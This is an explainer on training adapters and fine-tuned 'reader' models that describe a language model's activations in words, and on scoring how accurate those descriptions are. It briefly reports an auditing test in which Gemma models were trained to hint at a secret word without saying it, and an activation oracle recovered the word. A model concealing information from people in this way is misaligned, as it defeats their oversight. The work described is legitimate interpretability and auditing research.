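During training, b moves in whatever direction helps on average over all the pairs, and α grows if moving further along h tends to help. Training takes hours even though the adapter has only 4,097 parameters, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through an eight-billion-parameter model.

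The injection happens at layer 0, before the model processes the placeholder, so the choice of placeholder can't affect the description. Injecting later would let the earlier layers process the original token. Kharlapenko and colleagues mostly injected at layer 2, and a commenter on their post noticed that descriptions at high scales drifted towards letters of the alphabet and concluded that the "X" in the prompt was influencing them.

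To train a cross-layer adapter, researchers pool and shuffle the pairs from all layers, then follow the same procedure. For Llama-3.1-8B, Pepper and colleagues pooled SAE features from all 32 layers. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, they pooled contrastive vectors from the middle half of the layers, such as layers 7 to 20 of the 28-layer version.

The adapter receives no layer label, but someone who uses it on contrastive vectors may still need to know the layer. The model card for the largest Qwen adapter, agencyenterprise's *SelfIE Adapters for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, comes with 40 mean vectors, one for each of layers 20 to 59. Users have to subtract the mean for the right layer from an activation before they apply the adapter, so the procedure as a whole is not layer-agnostic. Subtracting a single mean for all layers would leave each layer's own offset in the vectors, so it would probably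 require training a new adapter on vectors prepared the same way.

SAE decoder vectors avoid this problem because they need no mean subtraction.

### Where the pairs come from

SAE features often come with descriptions, typically written by a language model that summarizes what the texts that most activate a feature have in common. Pepper and colleagues used 45,418 features from Goodfire's SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and 61,521 from its SAE for layer 50 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. For other layers, they used Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama Scope SAEs come from the base model, but the adapters work with the version trained to follow instructions.

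Automatic descriptions can be poor. In the Goodfire data, 51 features share the description "The assistant should complete a code snippet", including the event-listener feature. Training can average out some of this noise, since the adapter has to fit thousands of descriptions with one function, but not a mistake that most of the descriptions share.

Contrastive vectors don't require an SAE, so this training data is available for any model with public weights. Pepper and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a prompt and five descriptions for each Wikipedia topic, and repeated this four times, which produced about 840,000 descriptions for roughly $300. They required every description to identify its topic uniquely. For example, "German poet and writer of the 19th century" would be too vague for Heinrich Heine because it fits many other people.

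They cared more about consistency than about whether Claude had understood the title. If Claude takes "Bit" to mean a binary digit, it also writes the prompt about binary digits, so the vector and the descriptions still match. Descriptions that disagree with each other are a problem. "Left Ginza" is part of a Mandaean scripture, but some of Claude's descriptions called it a district of Tokyo. A final consistency check removed such cases and kept 49,637 of 50,005 topics. According to Pepper and colleagues' project page, 44,673 of these were used for training and 4,964 for validation.

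### How large should the adapter be?

Pepper and colleagues compared adapters ranging from no parameters to a full matrix. The table gives each adapter's loss on held-out vectors from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4,096. U and V are d × r matrices, where r is the rank.

| Adapter | f(h) | Parameters | Loss, Llama Scope | Loss, Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | h | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
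| Scale only | αh | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| Scalar affine | αh + b | d + 1 = 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| Low-rank only, r = 4 | UVᵀh + b | d + 2dr = 36,864 | 2.002 | 1.811 |
| Scalar affine + low-rank, r = 4 | αh + UVᵀh + b | d + 1 + 2dr = 36,865 | 1.694 | 1.293 |
| Low-rank only, r = 64 | UVᵀh + b | 528,384 | 1.646 | 1.247 |
| Scalar affine + low-rank, r = 64 | αh + UVᵀh + b | 528,385 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
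| Scalar affine + low-rank, r = 256 | αh + UVᵀh + b | 2,101,249 | 1.622 | 1.195 |
| Full-rank | Wh + b | d² + d = 16,781,312 | 1.743 | 1.160 |

A loss is easier to interpret as a probability. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard here, a loss of L means the model assigns the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of e^−L. On Llama Scope, this is 0.8% with the identity, 17% with the scalar affine adapter and 20% with the best adapter in the table. Losses can't be compared across the two columns, because the descriptions differ in style and length.

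Most of the improvement comes from the bias vector b. On Llama Scope, learning a scale reduces the loss by 0.29, and adding b reduces it by another 2.76, or about 85% of what the best adapter achieves. Because b is the same for every input, it can't distinguish one feature from another, and part of its effect must come from making the model write in the style of the training descriptions. This is a good reason not to judge an adapter by its loss alone. An adapter that outputs only the bias, f(h) = b, would show how much of the improvement comes from style, but the comparison doesn't include one.

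A low-rank addition lets the adapter treat some directions differently from others. Vᵀh reduces the vector to r numbers, and U turns them back into a vector of length d. Without the αh term, the model receives only the information in those r numbers. This explains why the low-rank adapter with r = 4 does worse than the scalar affine adapter despite having nine times as many parameters. At r = 64, including αh makes much less difference.

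### Why the full matrix overfits on one dataset

On Llama Scope, the full-rank adapter largely memorised its training set, with a loss of 0.64 on the training data but 1.743 on held-out features. Stopping early doesn't help much. After one pass through the data, its validation loss was 1.691, while the scalar affine adapter with a low-rank addition was at 1.661 and kept improving until the third pass.

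The scalar affine adapter can't memorise individual vectors. For any two inputs,

f(h₁) − f(h₂) = α(h₁ − h₂)

so every pair of outputs has the same relationship as the inputs, apart from the common scale. A full matrix has no such restriction. It can send up to 4,096 linearly independent vectors to any outputs whatsoever. With more vectors than that it has to compromise, but many different outputs might lead the model to write the same description, so there is a lot of slack.

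Pepper and colleagues call this overfitting catastrophic. That seems too strong from validation loss alone, because the full-rank adapter's loss of 1.743 is still slightly better than the scalar affine adapter's 1.787. The damage is clearer on new kinds of vectors, where the simpler adapters transfer better.

On the Wikipedia topics, the full matrix gives the lowest validation loss. Pepper and colleagues attribute this to the vectors' intrinsic dimension, meaning the number of directions in which they vary. The topic vectors vary mostly within about 200 directions, whereas the SAE decoder vectors spread across nearly all 4,096. If the inputs lie in a 200-dimensional subspace, only the effect of W on that subspace matters. Specifying that effect takes 200 × 4,096 = 819,200 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so the adapter has much less capacity to memorise.

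The datasets also differ in how many descriptions each vector has, about 17 for a topic and one for an SAE feature. Pepper and colleagues ran two controls to see whether this was the real cause:

- They trained a full-rank adapter on the Wikipedia topics with only the article title as the description. A gap opened between training and validation loss, but validation loss kept falling throughout the run.
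- They gave each Goodfire feature five paraphrases in addition to its original description. Validation loss reached its minimum 36% of the way through the first pass and then rose. With six descriptions per vector, the adapter had by then met each vector about twice.

These results make the number of descriptions an unlikely explanation, but they don't establish that intrinsic dimension is the right one, because the datasets also differ in description quality. Claude wrote the topic descriptions to identify their topics uniquely, while many of the SAE descriptions are vague or wrong, and paraphrasing a wrong description doesn't correct it. An adapter can fit noise only by memorising it, so noisy descriptions could also produce this pattern. Replacing the topic descriptions with vaguer ones while keeping the same vectors could separate the two explanations.

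The size of the dataset matters as well. Pepper and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-9B with two SAEs for the same layer:

| Adapter | Loss, SAE with 16,000 features | Loss, SAE with 131,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar affine | 1.960 | 2.008 |
| Scalar affine + low-rank, r = 64 | 2.075 | 1.879 |
| Full-rank | 2.327 | 1.986 |

Adding any capacity to the scalar affine adapter made results worse with the small SAE, but the rank-64 addition helped with the large one, and even the full matrix slightly beat the scalar affine adapter there.

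All of the architecture comparisons used a single layer, and the Llama adapter trained on data pooled across layers was scalar affine. Pooling 32 SAEs with about 32,000 features each gives around a million vectors, several times more than any of the single-layer datasets. An adapter that overfits on one layer might do well on the pooled data, so a rank-64 addition would be worth trying there.

Pooling vectors from many layers could also raise their intrinsic dimension. The figure of 200 directions is for topic vectors from layer 19. If topics change direction with depth, the pooled vectors will span more directions, and the full matrix will have more capacity to memorise. A principal component analysis of the pooled vectors before training would give a rough idea of this risk.

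Full matrices work fine in the tuned lens, which has one for every layer. Pepper and colleagues suggest that this is because predicting a single token is a more constrained task than writing a description. The supply of data probably matters at least as much, since a tuned lens can train on fresh activations from any text, while an adapter sees the same labelled vectors repeatedly.

### Choosing the injection scale

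Training makes the scale less critical, but it still matters. To describe a new vector, Pepper and colleagues first scale it to length 1, giving ĥ, and then multiply it by a number s before applying the adapter:

f(sĥ) = αsĥ + b

In training, s is always 1. A smaller s gives the bias more weight and makes the output more like a typical training description, while a larger s gives the vector more weight. If s is much too large, the bias has too little influence to keep the model on task. For the event-listener feature, one adapter produced a statement about explaining how to use a new concept at s = 0.5, a correct description at 1.3 and 2.1, and a remark about English prepositions at 5.5. Over 1,000 features, this adapter's accuracy peaked at s = 2.1, about twice the training value. It had learned from descriptions in capital letters, but its best descriptions were about as accurate as those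 of a normal adapter.

Pepper and colleagues choose from a grid of twelve values between 0.1 and 23.3, each roughly 1.6 times the one before. For each combination of adapter and dataset, they use a small sample to find the best six consecutive values. They then generate one description per value and keep the highest-scoring description.

The project page by Pepper and colleagues gives approximate counts of how many of the six scales worked for each of 3,243 Llama Scope features. A scale counts as working if at least one of ten texts written from the description activates the feature.

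| | Untrained | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|
| No scale works | 51% | 31% |
| All six scales work | 9% | 28% |
| Average number that work | 1.6 | 3.0 |

So even with a trained adapter, a single scale picked at random from the six would fail about half the time. Users can test each candidate description of an SAE feature by checking whether the feature responds, but they have no such test for an ordinary activation. They can instead rely on s = 1, or generate descriptions at several scales and look for content that recurs. Agreement between scales is only weak evidence, however, because the same bias contributes at every scale.

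The best scale for a pooled adapter may also vary with depth. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the most obvious reason for this. But if the user has to calibrate a different s for each layer, they still need to know which layer a vector comes from. A builder should therefore fix one set of scales for all layers before comparing the adapter with layer-specific ones.

### Data, computing time and other models

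Pepper and colleagues trained scalar affine adapters on different fractions of the Goodfire features to find out how much data is needed. Returns diminished after 20,000 to 30,000 vectors, both on held-out Goodfire features and on Llama Scope. A larger adapter would presumably benefit from more vectors than that. The experiment covers only one layer, so it doesn't measure how many vectors per layer a pooled adapter needs. That number may be far below 20,000 if the layers have much in common.

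Pepper and colleagues used standard training settings for Llama-3.1-8B: AdamW, a learning rate of 0.01 with cosine decay, batches of 256, and one pass through the Wikipedia data or up to five through the smaller datasets. They started the scale α at 5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they started it at 30 and halved the batch size.

On A100 GPUs, they report these training times:

| Model size | Time | GPUs |
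|---|---|---|
| 7–14 billion parameters | 4–6 hours | 1 |
| 32 billion | 6–8 hours | 2 |
| 70–72 billion | 9–15 hours | 3 |

It is unclear whether the times for the larger models are elapsed hours or totals over all GPUs. Elsewhere, the paper gives about 10 GPU-hours for training at the 70-billion-parameter scale, which fits only if the times are totals. The estimate of 50–80 GPU-hours for all training also suggests they are totals. If they are elapsed hours, the largest adapters took 27–45 GPU-hours each. Evaluation took about 136 GPU-hours in total, so a similar project would probably need more GPU time to check descriptions than to train the adapter.

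Trained adapters beat untrained injection on every model family that Pepper and colleagues tried, but the best architecture varied. They scored each adapter by how often its descriptions were closer to the right Wikipedia topic than to any of the roughly 50,000 others. The scalar affine adapter scored 79% on Llama-3.1-8B, 47% on Gemma-2-9B and 8% on Qwen-2.5-7B, while the full matrix scored 94%, 81% and 53% respectively. Adding a rank-64 term to the scalar affine adapter raised its score on Qwen to 51%.

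The scalar affine adapter can't rotate a vector, so it works only if the model can interpret a direction from the middle of the network when it appears at the input. Llama seems able to do this for most topics, but Qwen for only a few. The success of the rank-64 term suggests that Qwen needs a correction in only a limited number of directions. The scalar affine adapter is therefore a sensible baseline for a new model, but it may not work well enough to be the default.

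The difference also affects how to interpret the cross-layer results for the two families. The pooled Llama adapter applies the same scale and bias to every vector, but the pooled Qwen adapters are full matrices, which could in principle treat layers differently. If vectors from layers 7 and 20 occupied separate subspaces, for example, one matrix W could apply a different map to each. A pooled full-rank adapter may well be the better tool, but its success is weaker evidence that the layers share directions.

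### Other ways to train an adapter

*SelfIE*-style adapters learn only from descriptions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains its adapter on aligned pairs of vectors from a source layer and a target layer, so the adapter learns to convert vectors from one layer into the form they take at another. It also fine-tunes the model that writes the descriptions, but only above the injection layer. The layers below stay frozen so that the SAE directions keep their meaning. This approach requires knowing which vectors correspond across layers. A pooled adapter doesn't, because vectors from layer 5 and layer 25 can each have their own description.

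*Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses one model to describe the activations of another. A scale and a bias are unlikely to be enough, because two models don't share a residual stream. The adapter is instead an MLP or a Q-Former (an attention-based module), and it turns an activation into several input vectors for the describing model. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) explains that in the first stage of training, the describing model stays frozen while the adapter learns to make it reconstruct the text that produced the activation. Any text can serve as training data because nobody has to describe the vectors, so a large adapter is less likely to end up memorising a small dataset. The second stage teaches the system to answer questions about activations, which requires changing the describing model itself.

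## Fine-tuned reader models that are told the layer or given several layers

An adapter changes only the vector that goes into a frozen model. Another approach is to fine-tune the model itself on questions and answers about injected activations, so that it can respond to whatever question the user types instead of producing one standard kind of description. Most of these reader models are not layer-agnostic. They get the layer number in the prompt, get activations from several layers together, or work on only one layer.

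### LatentQA

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced this approach in 2024 under the name LatentQA. Their training data come from conversations in which the system prompt gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a proprietary language model wrote both the instructions and the questions and answers about them. For example, the answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" might be "Formal and professional".

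The activations come from the system prompt, the user's message, or the user's message together with the assistant's reply. If they come from the user's message alone, the tokens usually contain nothing about the trait, so the reader has to recover it from information the attention blocks carried forward from the system prompt.

The reader starts as a copy of the model under study. Pan and colleagues replaced placeholder tokens at the copy's first layer with the activations, and fine-tuned the copy to answer correctly. They found that activations from halfway through the network worked best.

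### Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues kept the LatentQA conversations but made them a small part of a larger training set. Of about a million examples, 64,000 come from LatentQA and 336,000 are yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other 600,000, the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations. These examples can be made from any text because they don't need human labels.

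Each example uses activations from a single layer, at 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's depth. The prompt starts with the layer number, followed by one placeholder (a question mark) for each activation and then the question. With three activations from layer 18, it would read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

The injection happens after the second transformer layer. If hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder i, and vᵢ is the activation to be described, the new activation is

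hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Dividing by ‖vᵢ‖ discards the length of the injected activation, and multiplying by ‖hᵢ‖ gives it the same length as the activation already at the placeholder. This step, called norm matching, injects activations from early layers, activations from late layers and differences between activations at the same strength, so the user doesn't need to search for an injection scale. The placeholder's own activation stays in the sum. If the two vectors are at right angles, each contributes half of the squared length of the result.

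LatentQA replaces the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing it too, but switched to adding because the activations at the placeholder positions grew during training, by a factor of 20 with injection after the first layer and 100,000 with injection after the second.

The fine-tuning used LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a low-rank addition to each. Switching the additions off recovers the original model, so one copy in memory can both produce the activations and be trained to read them. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3.

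The oracles also worked on models that others had fine-tuned, although their training included no activations from such models. In one test, Gemma models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracles are often wrong, and they give an answer even when they have little evidence.

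### Does the oracle need the layer number?

Karvonen and colleagues report two experiments on layers, but neither removes the number from the prompt.

One of them varies only the injection layer. For Llama-3.3-70B, injecting after the first layer instead of the second lowered performance by 1–11% across three tasks. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the training loss was about the same either way. These results are useful for building an oracle, but they don't concern the source layer.

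The other experiment varies the layer the activations come from. On yes/no questions, the oracles did about equally well at 25%, 50% and 75% depth. They also did well at 33% and 66%, which were not in the training data. At 0% and 10% they did much worse, either because early activations contain less of the relevant information or because they are too different from the training activations. Harder tasks were more sensitive to depth. On all three tests with models that keep a secret, activations from 75% depth gave worse results than those from 50%.

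If the prompts for the layers at 33% and 66% followed the usual format, they contained layer numbers that were absent from the oracle's training, yet its answers were still good. The oracle may mostly ignore the number, or it may interpolate between numbers it was trained on. One could test this by training a second oracle without the number, or by giving the existing one false numbers. Karvonen and colleagues report neither test, so their results don't show whether the layer number helps.

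(Their oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 is a different case. It trained on activations from one middle layer only, so it is layer-specific.)

### Several layers at once

An Activation Oracle trains on activations from three depths but gets only one depth per question. *Building Better Activation Oracles* gives it activations from several layers at once, an idea from co-author Niclas Luick. The prompt then has a group of placeholders for each layer, so ten tokens at six depths need 60 placeholders. Each activation goes in with the norm-matched formula.

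The first experiments with these multi-layer oracles used the same yes/no tasks as Karvonen and colleagues, including seven tasks that were not in the training data. With Qwen3-4B, the average accuracy on the seven unseen tasks was:

| Layers per question | Accuracy | Gain over one layer |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 65% | |
| Three | 71.6–72.2% | 6.6–7.2 points |
| Six | 73.7–76.4% | 8.7–11.4 points |

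Using three layers gave a similar gain of 5.8–7.7 points on Qwen3-8B. The ranges cover versions that sampled different numbers of token positions from each training text. Extra layers made little difference on tasks from the training data. More training examples don't explain the gain, since multi-layer versions with about 400,000 examples still beat the single-layer oracle, which had about a million.

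Most of the improvement came from identifying the language of a text and telling whether a sentence is about one person or several. Accuracy on these two tasks rose from around 60% to 80–90% with six layers. Both properties are fairly superficial, and a model may represent them most clearly in its early layers. The experiments therefore don't show whether the multi-layer oracle combines information from several depths or just benefits from receiving the one layer that suits the question. Testing a single-layer oracle at its best layer for each task would be a fairer comparison. Giving an oracle the same activation three times would also help show how much of the gain comes from having more placeholders.

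*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports smaller gains on Qwen3-8B. Its benchmark, AObench, includes tasks such as predicting whether a model is about to revise its reasoning, and scores are adjusted so that guessing gives zero. Moving from layer 18 (50% depth) to layer 22 raised the score by 0.025. Using layers 21 to 25 together raised it further, with a reported gain of 0.05, but it is unclear whether that gain is relative to layer 18 or layer 22.

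For comparison, replacing the LatentQA conversations with questions about what a model writes next in its own chain of thought raised the score by 0.066, from 0.244 to 0.310. A language model chose the new questions to be hard to answer from the preceding text alone. For anyone improving an oracle, the training questions are probably a better place to start than the number of layers.

The five layers in this experiment are also close together, covering only 58–69% depth. Activations at neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so the extra layers may mainly help the oracle average out noise. The paper recommends using a single layer at about 65% depth because it gets most of the benefit with shorter prompts and faster training.

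### Readers trained on one layer at a time

Another way to learn about depth is to train a separate reader for each of several layers and compare the readers. Two papers from 2026 do this, with nearly opposite results.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains separate readers for six layers of Qwen3-4B, from layer 3 to layer 33. The readers learned something useful at every depth, but those for middle and late layers did slightly better.

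*SAEVerbalizer* reads SAE decoder vectors from three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. It measures how often a generated description agrees with an existing one, according to a language model acting as judge. With 12,000 training pairs per reader, the agreement on 1,000 unseen features was:

| Model | About 25% depth | 50% | 65% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% | 18.7% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
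| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% | 39.4% | 40.3% | 24.5% |

The early layers do much better here. Neither trend is a good measure of how much meaning the layers contain, because the two papers differ in several important ways.

The injection point is probably the most important difference. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* always injects at the embedding layer, so the describing model can use all its layers whichever layer the activation came from. *SAEVerbalizer* injects each vector at the layer it came from, so only the later layers can process it. In the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, this leaves about 45 layers to turn a vector from layer 16 into a description, but only about 8 for a vector from layer 53. The paper suggests this explanation.

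The inputs differ too. A reader can answer questions about a text from an activation at its end only if that activation contains information about the whole text, which takes several layers to gather. A decoder vector represents one feature, so this gathering isn't needed. Late features may also be harder to describe. The reference descriptions come from texts that activate a feature, and they can miss its effect on the model's output, which may matter more near the end of the network. Each layer in the *SAEVerbalizer* comparison also has its own SAE, and some SAEs may have clearer features than others.

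One could test the first explanation by injecting late-layer features at an early layer and checking whether the scores recover. Pepper and colleagues' adapters already inject at layer 0 regardless of the source layer, so their results by depth don't have this problem.

### Natural language autoencoders

The readers so far all learn from supplied answers or descriptions. A natural language autoencoder, the pair of describing and reconstructing models introduced earlier, does not need them. Its training favours descriptions from which the second model can accurately reconstruct the original activation h. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the describing model receives the activation, multiplied by a fixed number, in place of a token embedding, and the results are quite sensitive to that number. The original version was then fine-tuned on LatentQA so that it could also answer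 questions.

The same paper tried this style of injection for Activation Oracles on Qwen3-8B. Every run did significantly worse than runs using the norm-matched formula, though there was no formal comparison. Doubling the strength of the norm-matched injection helped a little overall and raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%.

The autoencoder for Qwen3-8B described earlier works on layer 24 only. If the method were extended to many layers without layer labels, training would favour descriptions that hint at the layer, perhaps through their choice of words. The same topic has different activations at layer 5 and layer 25, so the second model can reconstruct h more accurately if the description reveals the layer. Giving the layer number to the second model, but not to the one that writes the description, would remove most of the incentive to include such hints and leave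 the describing model layer-agnostic.

### Fine-tuning or a small adapter?

Pepper and colleagues prefer adapters mainly because fine-tuning alters the model being interpreted, and so might alter the representations under study. This is less of a problem for Activation Oracles because the activations come from the model with the LoRA additions switched off, so only the reader changes. But a fine-tuned reader can learn to answer questions without using the activation much. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested this by keeping the fine-tuned weights and removing the activation input. Performance on classification questions stayed well above that of the original model, but it was much weaker on questions about specific facts. A reader may therefore score well on yes/no questions in large part by using information in the questions rather than the activation.

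Fine-tuning can also make a reader worse at tasks it has already learned. In the same paper, fine-tuning a reader on fact retrieval after training it on classification and summaries lowered its similarity score on the original tasks from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on all the tasks together avoided the drop. With a frozen model, one can add a new adapter and keep the old one.

The main advantage of a fine-tuned reader is that it can take a whole sequence of activations and answer a specific question, such as what the secret word is, whereas an adapter of the kind Pepper and colleagues trained gives a general description of one vector. An adapter alone may not be enough to answer such questions. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, an adapter that had learned to make a frozen model reconstruct the source text only modestly improved the model's answers to questions about that text. However, that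 adapter was never trained on questions, so the comparison is biased towards fine-tuning. For auditing a model, the flexibility of fine-tuning is probably worth the extra complexity.

The scalar affine adapter is better than a LoRA for testing whether layers share a representation, because it can't treat one layer differently from another. A rank-64 LoRA for Qwen3-4B has about 132 million parameters, enough to learn to treat each layer differently whether or not the prompt includes the layer number.

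## Checking whether a description is true of the activation

A description can be fluent whether or not it is true, so researchers have to check it against something else. They can test a description of an SAE feature on new texts, and they can compare a description of a contrastive vector with the vector's known topic, but neither check is available for an ordinary activation from the middle of a conversation.

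### Generation scoring

Pepper and colleagues test descriptions of SAE features mainly by generation scoring, which measures whether texts written from a description activate the feature:

1. Give the description to the model in an ordinary prompt, with no injected vector, and ask for a very short conversation that exhibits it.
2. Sample several conversations, often ten per description.
3. Run the model on each conversation and compute the feature's score at every token.
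4. Count a hit if the feature is active on at least one token, ignoring the marker at the very start of the text, where many features are spuriously active.

The hit rate is the share of conversations that are hits. Coverage is more lenient, since a feature is covered if any of its candidate descriptions produces at least one hit.

The event-listener feature, number 41101 in Goodfire's SAE, shows how well this can separate descriptions:

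| Source | Description | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "The assistant should complete a code snippet" | 2% |
| Untrained injection, scale 1 | A small hill | 0% |
| Untrained injection, scale 2 | A device that detects and reports events | 17% |
| Untrained injection, scale 3 | A formal meeting | 3% |
| Trained adapter, scale 1 | "Event listener and callback function definitions in code" | 100% |
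| Trained adapter, scale 2 | "The code that defines a new event handler or callback function" | 98% |
| Trained adapter, scale 3 | Code for event handling, typically in a graphical interface | 100% |

The training description is broadly true, since event listeners are code. But most code snippets don't contain one, so texts written from the description rarely activate the feature. The hit rate is therefore lower for vague descriptions as well as wrong ones.

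A hit rate near 100% doesn't show that a description is complete. "Click handlers on web pages" might also score 100% for this feature while leaving out most of what activates it. A low hit rate is ambiguous too, because the model may be bad at writing the kind of text described.

Some wrong descriptions also get hits. One weakly active token is enough for a hit, so almost any description will score well for a feature that is active on a lot of ordinary text. Untrained injection often produces nonsense, yet its hit rate on Llama-3.3-70B is surprisingly high, at 48.1%. Scoring each feature with a description of some other feature would show how often wrong descriptions get hits, but the main comparison has no such baseline.

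Coverage is even easier to satisfy. Each feature has six candidate descriptions with ten conversations each, which gives it 60 chances of a hit, and one hit is enough for it to count as covered. If all six were copies of a description with a true hit rate of 2%, like the training description above, the chance of at least one hit would be 70% (1 − 0.98⁶⁰).

### Detection scoring

Detection scoring starts from existing texts. A judge model reads a description and a set of snippets, and predicts on which snippets the feature is active. Comparing the predictions with the real activations gives precision (the share of accepted snippets on which the feature is active) and recall (the share of active snippets that the judge accepts). The F1 score combines them:

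F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 20 snippets, and the judge accepts 10 snippets, 8 of them correctly. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If the description is so broad that the judge accepts all 20, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. An F1 of 0.7 may therefore be only slightly better than the score from accepting every snippet, depending on how many snippets the feature is active on.

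The best description by one test is often a bad one by the other. Pepper and colleagues list the most extreme cases among 1,000 features of the 70-billion-parameter model, including these two:

| Feature | Description | F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6603 | "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" | 0.86 | 0% |
| 6603 | "Windows operating system release history and timeline" | 0.00 | 100% |
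| 3505 | "Someone's identity, abilities, or characteristics are being described or defined" | 0.71 | 0% |
| 3505 | "My existence or presence is" | 0.00 | 100% |

One proposed explanation is that a feature has a core of concepts that activate it strongly and a periphery that activates it less reliably. A broad description helps the judge accept snippets from the periphery, but a model asked to write text that fits it will rarely write about the core concepts. The model does write about them when given a narrow description, but the judge then rejects everything else.

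This is plausible, but probably only part of the explanation. An F1 of 0 means that the judge didn't correctly accept a single active snippet. If feature 6603 were mainly about Windows release history, we would expect at least a few of the snippets to be about it. Either the sample contains hardly any such snippets, or the judge was too strict. Also, "My existence or presence is" is a sentence fragment that happens to make the model write the right sort of text, not a description.

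The injection scale also affects the outcome. For each of two adapters, in 17 of the 20 most extreme cases, the description with the best hit rate came from a larger scale than the one with the best F1. This fits with the bias making descriptions more general, since its influence is stronger at small scales.

Pepper and colleagues pick the best candidate description separately for each test, so an adapter's hit rate and F1 usually come from different descriptions.

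### Retrieval among 50,000 topics

For contrastive vectors, Pepper and colleagues test whether the description points to the right topic. They combine each Wikipedia topic's title and descriptions into one document, then use a separate embedding model, GTE-large, to turn it into a vector that reflects its meaning. They embed the generated description in the same way and rank all of the roughly 50,000 topics by their similarity to it. Recall@1 is the share of cases in which the right topic ranks first, and recall@100 is the share in which it ranks in the first hundred. Random guessing would give a recall@1 of 0.002%.

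Retrieval takes little compute and needs no judge, but it doesn't test whether the details of a description are true. A description of Plato as a Spartan general who wrote *The Republic* would probably still be closest to Plato.

A model may also score low because it lacks information about a topic, rather than because it failed to read the vector. To separate these causes, Pepper and colleagues prompted Qwen models to describe each topic directly without using its name, and scored the descriptions with the same retrieval method. The adapters scored below this rough ceiling at all four model sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

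### What the adapters scored

These are the results for held-out features from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B, with six candidate descriptions per feature for every method:

| Candidates | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter with a low-rank addition | 69.7% | 0.747 |
| Scalar affine adapter | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Training description and five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Training description, six copies | 50.0% | 0.673 |
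| Untrained injection | 48.1% | 0.538 |

The main comparison is 69.7% against 50.0%, but about half of that gap comes from having six different wordings to choose from. The adapter beats the paraphrases by 9.3 points. It also covers more features (83.2%) than the paraphrases (79.8%) or untrained injection (61.9%).

The advantage is smaller on other models. On the Goodfire features of Llama-3.1-8B, the best adapter has a hit rate of 59.2%, compared with 56.1% for the paraphrases. On Gemma-2-9B, the rates are 38.9% and 39.1%. So adapters clearly beat their training descriptions on the largest model tested, and roughly match well-paraphrased ones on the others.

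The full-rank Llama adapter reaches a recall@1 of 93.7% on Wikipedia topics, compared with 1.3% for untrained injection. Both figures count the best of six descriptions, and only someone who already knows the topic can tell which one is best. With a single description at the training scale, recall@1 is 82.9% for the adapter and 0.04% without training. On unknown activations, the adapter's recall@1 is likely to be closer to 82.9%, and only if the vectors are prepared in the same way.

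Pepper and colleagues also trained a small Activation Oracle on the same data, using a rank-4 LoRA. It scored 81.6% on the topics and had a hit rate of 62.3% on the Goodfire features, so neither approach is clearly better on these tests.

Adapters transfer poorly between types of vector. The full-rank adapter trained on topics has a hit rate of 22.1% on Llama Scope features, worse than the 30.1% for untrained injection. In the other direction, no adapter trained on SAE features gets above 8.7% recall@1 on topics. Part of the problem is probably style. The best SAE-trained adapters still reach a recall@100 of 43–45%, so their descriptions are often close to the right topic but too general.

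The adapters' output for a zero vector fits this. Since f(0) = b, that output contains no information from an activation. The Llama adapter trained on topics produces "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", while the output of the one trained on Llama Scope includes "references to specific locations and their characteristics". An auditor should therefore be suspicious if the first adapter's description of an activation refers to a Russian composer.

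### How a reader can beat its training descriptions

An adapter can write better descriptions than the ones it learned from. Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy points, where the line can be closer to the truth than most of the points.

For example, suppose 100 features point in similar directions and all concern event handling. Ninety have descriptions that mention events, and ten have the useless one about completing a code snippet. A small adapter can't treat each vector separately, so it minimizes loss by making an event description about 90% likely for all of them. If the model then writes its most likely description, it will mention events even for the ten features with bad descriptions. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most of the descriptions share.

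The adapter occasionally produces a description that works when the training description fails completely. Of 4,541 held-out Goodfire features, 30 had no hits in ten texts for any paraphrase of the training description, but ten out of ten for one of the adapter's descriptions. On Llama Scope, the count was 87 of 3,243. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked feature 41101. To judge these counts, one would also want to know how often the reverse happens.

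### Selection on noise

Choosing the candidate with the highest hit rate partly rewards luck, because each hit rate is an estimate from a small number of texts.

If a description activates its feature exactly half the time and we score six identical copies of it on ten texts each, the copies will average five hits, but the highest of the six scores will average seven. Reporting only the highest score would therefore overstate the hit rate as 70%, on average, when it is really 50%.

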